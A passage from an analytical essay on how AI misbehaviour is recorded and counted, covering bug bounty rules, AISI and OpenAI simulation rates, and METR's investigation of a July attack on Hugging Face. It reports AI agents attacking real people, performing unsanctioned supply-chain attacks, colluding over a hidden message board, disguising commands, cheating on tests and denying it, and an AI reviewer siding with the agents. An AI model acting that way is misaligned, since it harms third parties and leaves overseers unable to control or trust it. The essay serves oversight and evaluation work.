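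A bug bounty would have handled this badly. A triager who ran Mythos 5 ten times under the same conditions would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of seeing five failures. Trying would also have been irresponsible, because any faithful attempt to reproduce the failures would have exposed real people to the agents again.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in September, before its public release, in similar evaluations where other language models simulated the entire computer environment. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the tool, called Petri, and confirms that the tests touched no real system. A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's programs depend on. Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain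 attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The main weakness of these rates is that a model may act differently when it notices signs that it is in a simulation. This awareness is hard to measure. OpenAI (2026) tracks something related, its models' reasoning about how they are being graded, but only when they write that reasoning out. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same behavior outside a simulation, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

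AISI also says that earlier incidents helped it design the September tests, and that finding failures no previous model has shown remains an open problem. Omissions from the record therefore do more harm than they appear to, because when a program closes a failure as unrepeatable, nobody designs the next evaluation around it.

### One model, four rates

By autumn, several groups had published rates of bad conduct for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's staff read the transcripts of its published capability tests by hand, looking for out-of-scope or forbidden actions taken to complete a task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. OpenAI's own simulation raised 73 flags of severity three or higher for Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra across 54,218 tasks, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts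 Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Test | What counted | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's capability tests | Attempted cheating | 12.6% of runs |
| AISI's runs with internet access | Unsanctioned action against real people or organizations | 2.9% of runs |
| AISI's simulation | Completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI's simulation | Severe flag | About 0.13% of tasks |

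(The last figure assumes that Sol ran as many tasks as Astra.) The rates differ by a factor of nearly 100, and all of them could be correct, because each test put the model in different situations and counted different conduct. Even the ranking of models changes, with Astra's rate more than four times Sol's in AISI's simulation but about half of Sol's in OpenAI's. Socket cautions that the better result does not show that Astra will respect limits in every environment.

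So neither a published rate nor a bug bounty count measures how often a model misbehaves in general. But a published rate comes with the number of runs, and readers can debate whether those runs resemble the use they care about. Readers can't calculate a rate from a list of accepted reports, because it doesn't include the total number of runs.

### Reconstructing an incident from logs

The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much investigators can learn from records alone. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that agents from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations were responsible. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI.

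An outsider could hardly have reported this behavior through a bounty program, let alone reproduced it, because about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A triager with access to the model would not have seen much either by starting one agent in a clean environment. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they had found a way to exchange messages, and what each one did depended on what the others had already written.

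METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on a copy of the agents' improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. The investigators estimated from this data that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set overrepresented agents that took part. After the investigators noted this, OpenAI ran a broader search for any agent that had touched the board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. To check what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant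 messages, but that the transcripts held a bit over 90 percent of the activity because many were incomplete.

The incident also yields two rates, much like failure A. About 58 percent of the agents that reached the board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5 percent of all agents joined. The higher rate is the relevant one for understanding how the board affected agents. Estimating how often such an evaluation goes wrong requires the lower rate and the number of evaluations in which nothing happened, which nobody has published.

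METR acknowledges that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because the transcripts were so long. They found that it made errors and sided with the agents too readily. Over 7 percent of the transcripts contained commands that agents had disguised, though only in small and obvious experiments. The investigators found no sign that agents had erased records afterward, but they could not rule it out.

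OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. It also admits to weighing the risk that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. That concern also filters what is reported about the most serious incidents, which only the company can open to inspection. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent inquiries into the causes of agent misbehavior and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

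The method is too expensive for a user whose spreadsheet was not deleted, since METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in computing credits. But the user can still apply the principle, because reading one session's log takes minutes.

### Which record would catch which failure

Each source of evidence has its own blind spot. Suppose someone collects conversations at random from the imaginary assistant and recognizes every failure in them. The chance of catching each fault at least once depends only on how many conversations there are:

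| Conversations examined | Chance of catching A | Chance of catching B |
|---|---|---|
| 122 (the size of AISI's exercise) | 0.0007% | 0.1% |
| 54,218 (the size of OpenAI's simulation) | 0.3% | 42% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 100 million (one full day of logs) | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

A bounty program would confirm A but miss B, while a large random sample would probably find B but miss A. This is a reason to keep both kinds of record and not to treat a clean result in one as a check on the other.

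The last row also assumes that a company can find every failure in its logs, which no company can do. The automated judge described earlier, which wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of good replies, would raise 1.1 million false alarms in one day of logs, compared with about 850 correct flags for B. Searching logs works when a failure leaves a clear sign, such as an error from the deletion tool followed by a claim of success, but subtly dishonest advice leaves no such sign.

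Small research studies share part of the bounty programs' bias toward frequent failures, because runs cost money. A team that can afford 300 runs will find and write about behavior that occurs in several percent of them. Published papers on deceptive agents therefore lean toward tests where failure is common, and someone who read only those papers would think agents behave worse than most users find they do.

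News coverage favors dramatic events and failures that many people can see at once. The OECD's incident monitor, which classifies events from news articles, labeled a product launch an incident or hazard because of what the model could do (*OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns*, 2026). But a thousand people a day could each find one file undeleted without any of them calling a reporter. The press does cover some failures that bounty rules exclude, such as Grok's outburst, and reporters don't require a 50 percent success rate.

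### Is the reproduction rule really to blame?

The arithmetic shows how a strict rule would affect failures like B, but there is little evidence of how often programs apply such a rule to them. No AI developer appears to publish how many reports it closed for each reason, and neither HackerOne's labels nor the research on rejected reports counts failed reproduction separately. The claim that reproduction rules bias the record against rare misbehavior is therefore an inference from the rules, supported by Google's account of careful reports describing behavior its staff could not reproduce.

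Other steps may well remove more failures than the reproduction rule does. Scope rules exclude reliable failures as well as rare ones. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety program even if they work every time, though it handles some of them in private campaigns on particular harms. The false claim about the spreadsheet fits no category in several programs, so for them *P*(in scope) is zero and the reproduction rule never applies.

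Even a published count of closures by reason could mislead, because it would depend on the order of the checks. Suppose that, of 1,000 reports, 80 percent are out of scope and, independently, 60 percent can't be reproduced. A program that checks scope first will close 800 as out of scope and 120 for failed reproduction. One that tries to reproduce everything first will close 600 for failed reproduction and 320 as out of scope. Both keep the same 80 reports. To learn what each rule excludes, a program would have to record the result of both checks for at least a sample of reports.

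Programs also lose reports before anyone checks them. On October 1, 2026, Google's open-source software program stopped taking product vulnerability reports until the end of the year. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. The developers of curl, a widely used download tool, had announced the end of their bounty program in January. Both programs cover ordinary software, but a program for model failures that closed for the same reason would record neither A nor B.

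More failures probably go unrecorded because nobody notices them than for any other reason. AISI found its agents' conduct through general security monitoring, up to three days after it began, and is now auditing past evaluations for similar behavior it may have missed. Axios reports that models often failed to admit cheating when AISI's staff questioned them afterward. If trained staff with full transcripts can overlook a failure for days, a user who never opens the folder has little chance of noticing one. If she believed a false reply, she would not report it even under a relaxed reproduction rule.

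Any program that applies a high threshold to rare failures is biased against them. The bias's share of the total loss is unknown and could be small.

### Working back from the record

An accepted report shows that a failure can happen. Under a 50 percent rule, it also suggests that someone found conditions in which the failure happens often. Estimating the failure's frequency requires dividing the number of confirmed reports by the probabilities in the formula, which nobody knows. Suppose a program confirms 20 reports of one failure in a year and reproduces the failure in 80 percent of the reports it tests. If users notice half of all occurrences and one in 50 of those who notice files a report, the failure happened about 2,500 times. If users notice one in 20 occurrences and one in 500 files a report, the same 20 confirmed reports mean it happened about 250,000 times.

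A threshold rule also distorts changes over time. Suppose safety training reduces the rate of failure A on its trigger from 60 to 40 percent. The number of failures falls by a third, and the chance that a report passes the five-in-ten test falls from 83 to 37 percent. Together, these reduce confirmed reports from about 18 a year to about 5. The improvement looks about twice as large as it is, and one more round of training could remove A from the record even though it still happened every day.

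A company could estimate the total number of failures, including those missing from its records, by comparing two records that filter in different ways. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in a second catch carry marks. Suppose that in one month a log search finds 200 false claims about deletions, users report 50 that staff confirm from the log, and 10 appear on both lists. The search found a fifth of the failures that users reported. If it also found a fifth of all such failures, there were about 1,000 that month.

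That estimate assumes that being on one list makes a failure no more likely to be on the other. But blatant failures are easier both to search for and to notice, so the lists overlap more and the estimated total is too low. If no user checks a false claim and the product keeps no record of what its tools returned, the claim will be missing from both lists no matter how long the company keeps counting.
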